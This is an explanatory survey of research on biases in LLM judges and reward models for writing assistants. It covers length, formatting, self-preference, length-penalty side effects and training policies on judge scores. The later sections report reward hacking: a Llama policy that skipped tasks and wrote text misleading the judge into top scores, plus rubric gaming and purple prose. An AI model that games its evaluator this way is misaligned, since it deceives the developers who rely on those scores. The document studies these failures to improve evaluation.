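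### The average reader and the person who asked

Most of these figures measure agreement with readers who didn't ask for the writing. Anyone who reads a story on Reddit can vote on it, so the score doesn't show whether the person who posted the idea liked the result. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In WritingPreferenceBench, instructors wrote the requests and other people marked the answers.

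Suppose the nurse's assistant writes two drafts, one a list of tips for sleeping after night shifts and the other the story of her failed experiments with blackout curtains. Seven in ten readers prefer the tips, but the nurse wants the story. A judge that picks the tips matches the majority label and agrees with 70% of individual readers, but it makes the wrong choice for her. Training it on more votes would only increase its confidence in the tips, because it needs information about what she wants to choose correctly.

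Overall agreement can hide this kind of error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked answers to Thai law exams. They all broadly agreed on 12 of the 15 items. On the other three, one examiner read the answers differently from the other two, and none of the models consistently shared that examiner's view. Two models still had a high overall correlation with that examiner because they agreed on the 12 undisputed items.

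One of the smaller tests of the LitBench grader comes closer to measuring agreement with the person who asked for the text. It used votes from LM Arena, a website where people type a request, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, so the voter is usually the requester. The grader matched Reddit's votes 78% of the time but agreed with these voters on only 54% of 1,959 pairs. In Chang and colleagues' test, strong reward models agreed with users about 77% of the time on general requests. The LitBench grader's low score may be due as much to the change from human stories to model-written text as to the change in who voted. Separating the two effects would require votes from both strangers and requesters on the same pairs.

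## Length and polish in judges' scores

A longer text often has more in it, so a judge that prefers longer stories may simply share the taste of LitBench's Reddit readers, who also preferred them. Another 150 words from the nurse's assistant about the blackout curtains would improve the article, but 150 words on why sleep matters would only make it longer, so a judge that rewards both additions has a length bias.

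Polish, such as headings and smooth sentences, can help a reader, but as with length, a judge may reward it regardless of the content. To measure either bias, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in length or polish but not in content. Such pairs are hard to make, and some published figures mix the effects of real improvements with those of bias.

### Padded answers and cut answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 questions, ten of them about creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each, 64 words on average, and an expanded version of about 178 words that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A fair judge should call these pairs a tie. The score is

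length score = share of pairs where the judge picks the longer text − share where it picks the shorter

A judge that never calls a tie and picks the longer text 70% of the time scores +0.40.

A judge could score low because it ignores padding or because it penalizes all long text. To tell these apart, Soumik also took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The longer text in these pairs is more complete, so a good judge should choose it.

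| Judge | Length score on padded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognise a more complete answer, and the Llama and Gemini judges also reward filler. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise text, but Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. It's safer to say that Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear preference.

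Soumik notes that in the padded pairs, the expanded version was sometimes shorter than the original, a flaw that may affect up to 16 of the 50 pairs. The score is based on which text was actually longer, so in those pairs a judge that preferred the longer text chose the original over the padded version.

The prompt also affects the scores. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and showing each pair in both orders raised Claude's score to +0.14. The same combination raised Claude's agreement with human votes on general chat answers from 58.0% to 69.5%. So a prompt that increases a judge's agreement with people can also make it more favourable to padding, perhaps because people's votes favour longer answers too.

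Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and all five models are now several generations old. The variation among them is probably the most durable finding. Anyone who trains on a judge's scores has to measure that judge's bias, because they can't assume its direction.

If labelled pairs already exist, there is a cheaper measure that needs no specially written texts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it for judges that read images:

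length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a bias of 0.20. This measure depends on the labels, so if the people who labelled the pairs rewarded padding, a judge that ignores padding will appear biased towards short text.

The same paper tests whether informative detail can mislead a judge when the detail is wrong. Judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. An assistant that invents a brand of curtain for the nurse's article makes the text more specific, and a judge that can't check the brand may well reward it.

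### What happens when lengths match

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, and winners were 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

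They then set a target length for each summary of 10% of its article's length. A program reported to the model how far each draft was from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it was within 10% of the target. Afterwards, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average difference in length between winners and losers shrank to about one word.

Part of the 17-point drop probably reflects real differences in quality rather than length bias. One of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, typically wrote only 23% of the requested length in its first draft, and a summary that short has to leave out most of the article. Judges were probably right to prefer the longer text in many of those pairs. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results can't show which wins were deserved. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily bias either, because a model that tends to write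 up to the limit might also write better summaries.

Matching the summaries' lengths also exposed a position bias. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs after the two summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. With length equal, they often had little other basis for choosing, and they usually favoured the summary printed next to the article.

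The same procedure could be used in training. If all the drafts in a GRPO group have nearly the same length, a length bias can't favour one over another. But somebody has to choose that length, and the nurse may need 900 words when the target is 700. Matching lengths also takes extra work, since only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, were within 10% of the target.

### Formatting the same words

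To test the effect of formatting, Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw 50 pairs in both orders. The score works like the length score, where +1 means the judge always chose markdown.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
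| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Markdown affects most of these judges more than padding does. To find out whether markdown was easier to read, Soumik and one volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which version the judges had chosen. They picked markdown in 57% of their comparisons, while four of the five judges picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to settle what readers want, especially when one of them designed the experiment. Still, they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the choice is largely a matter of taste.

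The topic columns are more relevant to collaborative writing than the average is. Each figure rests on only 20 verdicts, but markdown affected the verdicts of every judge except Llama much less in creative writing than in mathematics. A judge is therefore less likely to push the nurse's story towards bullet points than to push a cover letter or project plan that way.

Small design changes can distort tests of this kind. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) adds a single bullet to a factual answer and asks a judge which version is more faithful. The result depends on the answer's length. The test also shows the two versions in a fixed order, so a judge's tendency to choose the first or second text can be mistaken for an effect of the bullet.

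Scoring polish separately is one partial remedy, because it lets a developer see whether a rising total comes from smoother sentences. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a judge prompt for fluency alone, which states that a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent and that an answer should not lose points for being off topic. However, the judge may not be able to ignore content even when told to.

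### The same career in different words

Polish also includes wording, which is harder to vary without changing content. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had language models write a new one from the rest. They asked for 32 to 84 words, the range between the first and third quartiles of the human summaries' lengths. A judge then saw only the two summaries and chose the stronger.

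After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models chose their own text over the human text by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. In a two-way choice, that means they picked their own about 84% to 91% of the time.

Some of that preference may be deserved, because the human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words and many job applicants aren't good at describing themselves. Counts of pronouns and long words can only partly adjust for this. The experiment still shows how strongly wording can sway a judge when the career described is the same.

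The results also suggest that most of the preference is for machine prose in general. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences over human text, but neither it nor Llama 3.3 70B consistently preferred its own summaries to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own, by 69 points against Llama and 28 against GPT-4o.

### Judges and their own family's text

A judge that favours its own model family (itself and other models from the same developer) might just be recognising good work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore examines questions the judge got wrong, and measures bias as how much more often the judge votes for its own wrong answer than for a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

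*Play Favorites* (2025) instead adjusts the scores statistically for quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores, and GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The effect was small, about the size of the 0.02-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two close competitors.

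Zarei and colleagues found no preference for the judge's own text in their summaries. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was the only model that both wrote and judged. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 points of the rate the other three judges gave them, while ordinary disagreements among the judges were as large as 15 points. Two of those other three judges were also OpenAI models. If OpenAI's models favor each other's prose, both win rates would be higher and the comparison would not reveal it. The result is reasonable evidence against a large preference for its own text in this one model, but provides little evidence about whether judges favor text from models in the same family.

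Newer evidence points the other way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much. They showed this preference even when the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. The paper therefore describes the effect as an affinity for a kind of output. Rubrics did little to prevent it.

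If the affinity is for familiar wording, reward models should show it too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and ten language models. For each text, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under the others and compared that with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative.

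If a judge gives a fixed bonus to everything written by the policy's model family, the bonus cancels out in GRPO training. A preference for the family's typical phrasing doesn't cancel out, because some drafts contain more of that phrasing than others. The fixed bonus becomes a problem later, when a judge from the same family compares the trained assistant with competing assistants.

### What trained writers notice

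Readers with professional training seem to dislike some of the polish that judges don't penalize. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), readers with a Master of Fine Arts degree in writing and readers without such training compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by language models, without knowing which was which. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes the same kind of test, with excerpts of up to 450 words. The trained writers also wrote the human excerpts but never judged their own.

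| Readers | Chose the human text over a prompted model | Chose the human text over a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

(The paper gives 82.7% directly, and the other figures follow from the gaps and shifts it reports.) The prompted models worked from instructions and examples, while the fine-tuned ones had further training on a particular author's books. Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference, so they evidently had no fixed objection to machine text. The paper suggests that it removed the clichés and overly ornamental language that had put them off.

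These excerpts differ in content as well as finish, so this isn't a controlled test of polish. Still, lay readers were slightly more likely to choose the prompted model's text, so training a judge on their votes would do little to discourage clichés.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five sets of human preferences about writing and found that leading language models and reward models performed close to chance on them. In one example, a model rated its own paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature. The researchers then trained reward models on professional writers' edits, assuming that an edited passage is better than the original. These models' scores agreed with professionals' ratings of new text, including fiction and marketing. Edits are useful training data here because the two versions say much the same thing, so they differ mostly in the writing.

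### When a correction goes too far

Once developers know that a grader favours long answers, they can train it on data chosen to remove the preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested how well this works on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked however wordy they are. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded correct answer of about 480 words and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. A fair reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

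An older reward model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to discourage wordiness, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

The same reward models penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty and a reward model's bias against uncertainty both push an assistant towards flat assertion.

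Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, with GRPO on the reward

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. The figures below compare no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
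| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers by about 17%, as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without a penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was probably the cause.

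Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one bias pushes training towards another. Stated confidence rose only slightly, though, while accuracy fell sharply, and part of that fall could come from the length penalty being too strong for a small model. The experiment is convincing evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that the harm is mainly overconfidence.

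Length may also be linked to other traits. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although they found no significant change in flattery in their own training runs.

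### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a length correction on a fixed collection of texts. They score the texts with the reward model, measure how strongly the scores correlate with length, and adjust the model until the correlation disappears. This guarantees that the correction works on that collection. But training then produces new texts, selected because they score well under the corrected reward, and the collection contains no information about what those texts will be like.

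When training penalises drift from the starting model, its ideal end point is

new probability of a text ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The starting probability is part of the formula, so the same corrected reward can have different effects on different assistants. Suppose one assistant's shorter drafts are the ones that leave out a repeated paragraph. A length penalty makes it more concise. If another assistant's shorter drafts are the ones that leave out "this worked for me, but it may not for you", the same penalty makes it more certain. A test set of other people's texts would give both assistants the same result.

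Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses a simplified case, in which traits follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. There the side effect can be written down:

change in average confidence = −(λ / β) × covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's texts

Here λ is the penalty per unit of length. If shorter texts tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. For example, confidence rises by 0.04 when the covariance is −0.02 and λ / β is 2. It does not change if the covariance is zero.

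The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting model. Four starting models produce four different outcomes, although every statistic on the test set is identical. Even knowing the true quality of every text in the test set wouldn't help predict the outcome.

| | Other traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait shifts |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | The bias is gone | Improvement with a side effect |
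| True quality falls | Overcorrection | The bias has moved |

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the correction by training an assistant with and without it, then comparing the outputs on length, confidence, flattery and correctness. An alternative that takes less compute is to generate many answers from an untrained model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They advise doing this with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published works they surveyed includes all of this evidence.

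They also rechecked an existing method for removing length bias. With all requests pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, which is the comparison that matters for GRPO, the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter text, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before.

The hard part of applying this remedy to the nurse's article is measuring true quality. Unlike TriviaQA, her article has no answer key, so somebody would have to read the drafts. The list of traits also needs to fit the task. Invented facts and questions the assistant no longer asks seem worth counting, since both can shorten a conversation. The results reported for hidden-article systems that penalise length or effort mainly cover overlap, length and interaction, so an increase in confidently invented facts could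 have gone unnoticed.

### Longer documents

Most of these experiments use texts under 500 words. The few tests on longer documents are less controlled, but they suggest that judges still reward length. *MMReview* (2025) had language models review scientific manuscripts and found that the models' average scores rose with the length of the paper, while human reviewers' scores didn't follow the same pattern. The bias appeared whether the models read plain text or images of the pages.

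Chen and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software in general at length but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 and people gave it 5.87. They chose this case and one other to illustrate failures, so it can't show how common the error is. Something similar might happen to the nurse, whose assistant could write at length about sleep while saying very little about her.

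Judges aren't always less accurate on longer texts. Chen and colleagues divided the texts in each of their datasets into quarters by length and tested four judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys and one set of research reports, but not for creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pairs. Rubrics helped with research reports, raising average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set and from 42% to 48% on another that kept the original tables and layout. A rubric is therefore more promising against empty coverage than it was for the story pairs, where it hardly helped.

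The formatting results are the hardest to extend to long documents. A 64-word answer rarely needs headings, but a 10,000-word report is tiring to use without them, so a judge that scores the report higher for having headings may be right. Length penalties are also likely to have different effects, because drafts of a long document can differ by hundreds of tokens. With λ at 8, a difference of 500 tokens changes the reward by 40 points. CollabLLM used a smaller token penalty for documents to address the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues' answers averaged about 200 tokens, so it is still unknown how large the penalty can be before it makes long documents less accurate.

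## Two writing models trained on a judge's score

A judge's bias that looks small on a fixed set of texts can still do damage in training. Two experiments used a judge's score as the reward and then examined what the trained models wrote. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write long stories, and human readers preferred its writing to the original model's. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on general instructions and tested one of them on creative writing, where it won about 90% of comparisons by misleading the judge.

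In both experiments, the model receives one request and writes one answer. It cannot ask questions or get comments on a draft, so neither experiment involves collaboration.

### The closest collaborative experiment

No published system appears to train a writing assistant over several turns on a judge's score for the finished document alone. The hidden-article systems use word overlap, and the judge in CollabLLM's reward rates the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants over several turns, but its simulated user rates each reply separately. *MindCopilot* (2026), a co-writing system, uses an interaction metric for predicted continuations as its reward.

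*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as making a text more concise. After up to five exchanges, two judges that can see the goal each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The average of their scores is the reward used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. The document affects the reward only as part of the conversation.

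One assistant was trained with an ordinary prompted model as the user. Training raised its average score from the judges, measured with that same simulated user, from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements, each with two of the study's assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at every turn. They chose the trained assistant over the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

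Another assistant was trained with the same judges, but with a simulated user fine-tuned on real people's messages. The judges' score rose by a similar amount, from 60.9 to 82.5, and this time people chose the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. So the usefulness of the judges' score depended heavily on whether the simulated conversations resembled real ones. As in the CollabLLM study, only the people doing the writing gave opinions, and no outside readers saw the documents.

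### How POLARIS scores a story

Rajendhran and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B. They bought 100 short-story anthologies, selected 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a request that each story could have answered. During training, Gemini 3 Flash also judged every draft with a rubric:

story score = strengths − faults + bonus − penalty

Six strengths, including narrative arc, character and voice, are together worth up to 100 points. Ten faults, including generic language, contradictions and over-explanation, can take away up to 151. A bonus and a penalty, up to 8 points each, cover anything the other criteria miss, so the score can run from −159 to 108. The reward is this score divided by 108, minus deductions for repetition, wrong length and empty output. One training run took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the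 judge.

Rajendhran and colleagues revised the rubric during development to fix two mild forms of reward hacking. Models trained towards the strengths began to write purple prose, so the researchers added overwrought language to the list of faults. Shorter stories also scored too high, since the judge has fewer places to find a fault in a text with fewer sentences. The researchers now multiply the reward by a factor that decreases as a story gets shorter relative to its target length, and is about 0.71 for a story half as long as its target.

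### Why a human-written story helps

The drafts in a GRPO group may score more alike as training goes on, and comparing them then provides little training signal. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore put the original human-written story into each group alongside five drafts by the model. The story serves as an anchor, an example that usually scores higher than the model's drafts.

The model didn't write the anchor, but a program can compute the probability the model gives to each of its words, and training can raise that probability. The anchor's advantage is

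anchor's advantage = α × (anchor's score − average of the drafts) / standard deviation of the drafts

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps so that the human stories don't dominate at the start. The average and standard deviation exclude the anchor. The invented scores below show why this exclusion matters.

| Text | Score | Advantage with the anchor left out of the average | Advantage with the anchor counted as an ordinary draft |
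|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.44 | −1.26 | −0.94 |
| Draft 2 | 0.46 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Draft 3 | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| Draft 4 | 0.50 | +0.63 | −0.09 |
| Draft 5 | 0.52 | +1.26 | +0.19 |
| Human story | 0.64 | +2.02 | +1.87 |

If the anchor counted as an ordinary draft, it would raise the average so much that training would discourage four of the model's five drafts, including the second best. Leaving the anchor out of the average means the drafts are compared only with each other, and the anchor, a human story, separately pushes the model towards better writing. That push grows as the drafts' scores get closer together. If the scores were ten times closer, the anchor's advantage would be about 20.

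The anchor works partly by imitation, but imitation alone made the model worse. A version trained only to reproduce the same human stories scored −60.6 on the rubric, compared with 18.5 for the untrained model, and wrote more than twice the requested length on average.

Training on human stories also led the model to memorize parts of some of them. When given only a request, the trained model never copied 50 or more consecutive tokens from the original in 500 attempts. When also given the reasoning text used in training and the story's opening, it reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of 400 attempts. Rajendhran and colleagues restrict access to the model for this reason.

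### Better scores, even on longer stories

The test set has 180 new requests, with 30 in each of six length ranges. GPT-5.4, which had no part in training, judged the results with the same rubric.

| Writer | All lengths | 1,000–4,000 words requested | 8,000–12,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | 35.1 | −11.8 |
| Trained without the anchor | 49.7 | 55.5 | 37.7 |
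| Trained with the anchor | 52.1 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.8 | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 68.1 | 71.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the judge's score, since training without the anchor accounts for 31.2 of the 33.6 points gained. The anchor adds 6.4 points on the longest requests, but nothing at 6,000 to 8,000 words, where the two versions score 45.7 and 45.8. Each version was trained only once, so the 6.4-point gain could be partly luck. On three other writing benchmarks, the two versions score within a point of each other.

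The model never trained on a story longer than 4,000 words, so its score on requests for up to 12,000 is impressive. But in the top range it wrote only 72% of the requested length. At that rate, a 10,000-word request would typically produce about 7,200 words, less than twice the training limit. The untrained model wrote 88% of the requested length and scored much worse. Some of the difference in scores may be because shorter stories are easier to keep consistent.

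### What human readers thought

Two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing rated 60 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Each model had written one text for each of 20 requests from other benchmarks. Based on these ratings, the trained model had a win rate of 67.5% against the untrained one, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Its win rate against Qwen3.5-27B was roughly even, at 51.2%.

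This is evidence that training on a judge's score can produce writing that people like more. It doesn't show what effect the anchor had, because the readers never saw the version trained without it. They also read none of the answers to the 180 test requests, so the results for very long stories come only from judges.

The readers praised the trained model's voice and ambition but found its language heavy and its details sometimes contradictory. On another benchmark's 20-point scale for purple prose, where higher is worse, GPT-5.4 gave the trained model 14.5, the untrained model 15.5 and its own stories 6.8. Adding a penalty for overwrought language had evidently not solved the problem.

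The readers often disagreed with each other and with the judges. One wedding speech had an automatic score of 95 out of 100. One reader gave it 5 out of 5 and called it perfectly serviceable, while the other gave it 2 and complained of mismatched metaphors and a lack of continuity. A ghost story with an automatic score of 83 got a 4 from one reader and a 1 from another, who found it neither scary nor a ghost story. Rajendhran and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show how often such disagreements occur.

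### Small judges taught by a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale wanted to know whether a judge that reasons in writing before it scores is safer to train on than one that scores directly. As the standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores.

The direct judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO on the reward

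reward = 1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

An error of three points gives 0.89, and the largest possible error gives 0. Liu and colleagues then used each small judge to train three policies on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps. As training progressed, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained on one of the direct judges eventually received that judge's maximum score. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

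With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising. The policies improved slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. Going by the scores, the experiment had found a way to train safely on a small judge.

The researchers then read what the policies had written. In more than 100 answers that they inspected, the best-known example, a Llama-3.1-8B policy, consistently skipped the task and wrote text that misled the judge into accepting its failure to answer as correct. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the policy wrote no essay, and gpt-oss-120b gave its response 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions already included a rule to mark down text written to win a high score, and several further changes to the instructions didn't help.

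The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark it had not trained on, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its adjusted win rate in creative writing was 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's and slightly below that of OpenAI's o3. The benchmark's statistical adjustment for length and formatting biases had raised that rate from 85.6%, so the adjustment offered no protection here.

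The two policies that started from Qwen models didn't score as high on Arena-Hard. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons, again with misleading text.

### Why agreement on a test set was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but gives partial credit for near misses. Alpha values here are multiplied by 100.

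| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

The 14B direct judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but of the two, only the 4B judge led to high scores. The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all and still did not lead to high scores. None of these agreement figures indicated that the highest-scoring policy would stop answering requests.

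*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to see why:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Suppose that among ordinary answers, quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and bias only 0.5. If the two are unrelated and random error is negligible, the judge's score has a correlation of 0.97 with true quality. The judge looks accurate because ordinary answers hardly vary in whatever it is biased towards. But a policy that finds text with a quality of 1 and a bias of 8 gets a score of 9, and the test set contains no such text.

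Training also searches for weaknesses in the judge far more thoroughly than a test does. At 1,024 answers or more per step, a full run produces at least 1.2 million answers, compared with 738 in the test set. The test would almost certainly miss a weakness that appears once in 100,000 answers, but the policy would probably come across it during training, and GRPO would reinforce the answers that exploit it. The judge accuracies measured on fixed pairs of stories have the same limitation as the test.

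The reasoning judges probably failed differently because they were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A direct judge has its own weaknesses, so text that exploits them doesn't score well with gpt-oss-120b. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b probably shares some of its weaknesses, so text that exploits them gets undeserved high scores from both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning judges trained without that imitation led to the same kind of collapse as direct judges, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

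### Rubrics and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each request and gave it to the 14B direct judge. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for a judge without special training, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained judge. The policies still learned to exploit the trained judge when it had the rubrics.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a poor answer meets every item of a model-written rubric and gets full reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to add wordy evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores from rubric judges. A rubric covers only the qualities its writer thought to check, so a policy can fail in ways the rubric doesn't list.

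The weight given to each item can also change which model scores higher. EQ-Bench Longform, a story benchmark that Rajendhran and colleagues used, has a standard formula that gives the absence of forced metaphors five times the weight of other criteria. Their failed imitation model wrote repetitive text with hardly any metaphors, so it scored 41.9, compared with 32.2 for the untrained model. With equal weights, the imitation model scored 26.0 and the untrained model scored 42.6.

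A rubric can still help pass on a better grader's judgement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model turns an expert grader's critiques and scores of short stories into a rubric for a weaker grader. The aim is for the two graders to agree on each story's advantage rather than its absolute score.

Longer reasoning by the judge had a clearer effect in the Meta and Yale experiments. The 8B judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and then 89.3. gpt-oss-120b's scores showed the worst reward hacking in policies trained with the low-effort judge and were highest for those trained with the high-effort judge. But a policy could raise those scores either by giving better answers or by deceiving gpt-oss-120b more effectively, so they don't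 show that the judge's longer reasoning made the policies more useful.

### Would ordinary checks catch the problem?

Surely no competent developer would release the Llama policy, a writing assistant that refuses to write. Anyone who read a few of its answers would notice, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem. The experiment shows why developers shouldn't rely on automatic scores alone, and they can read the answers too.

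Human checks are much less effective at detecting small declines. Suppose training makes an assistant's prose slightly worse, so that readers choose it over the previous version 45% of the time instead of 50%. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 780 independent comparisons. The POLARIS study had 40 comparisons for each pair of models. At its readers' average pace of 13 minutes a text, 780 comparisons of two texts each would take about 340 hours. A developer could do this once before release, but not every few hours during training.

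Anchors offer less protection than they seem to, because the same judge scores the anchor and the drafts. If drafts that mislead the judge average 0.90 and the human story gets 0.64, the anchor's advantage is negative and training makes good human prose less likely. The margin between human and model stories may already be small. When Gemini 3 Flash compared stories in pairs, human authors led the POLARIS model by 45 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. An anchor can still serve as a warning, since a developer should look closely at any policy whose drafts regularly outscore published stories.

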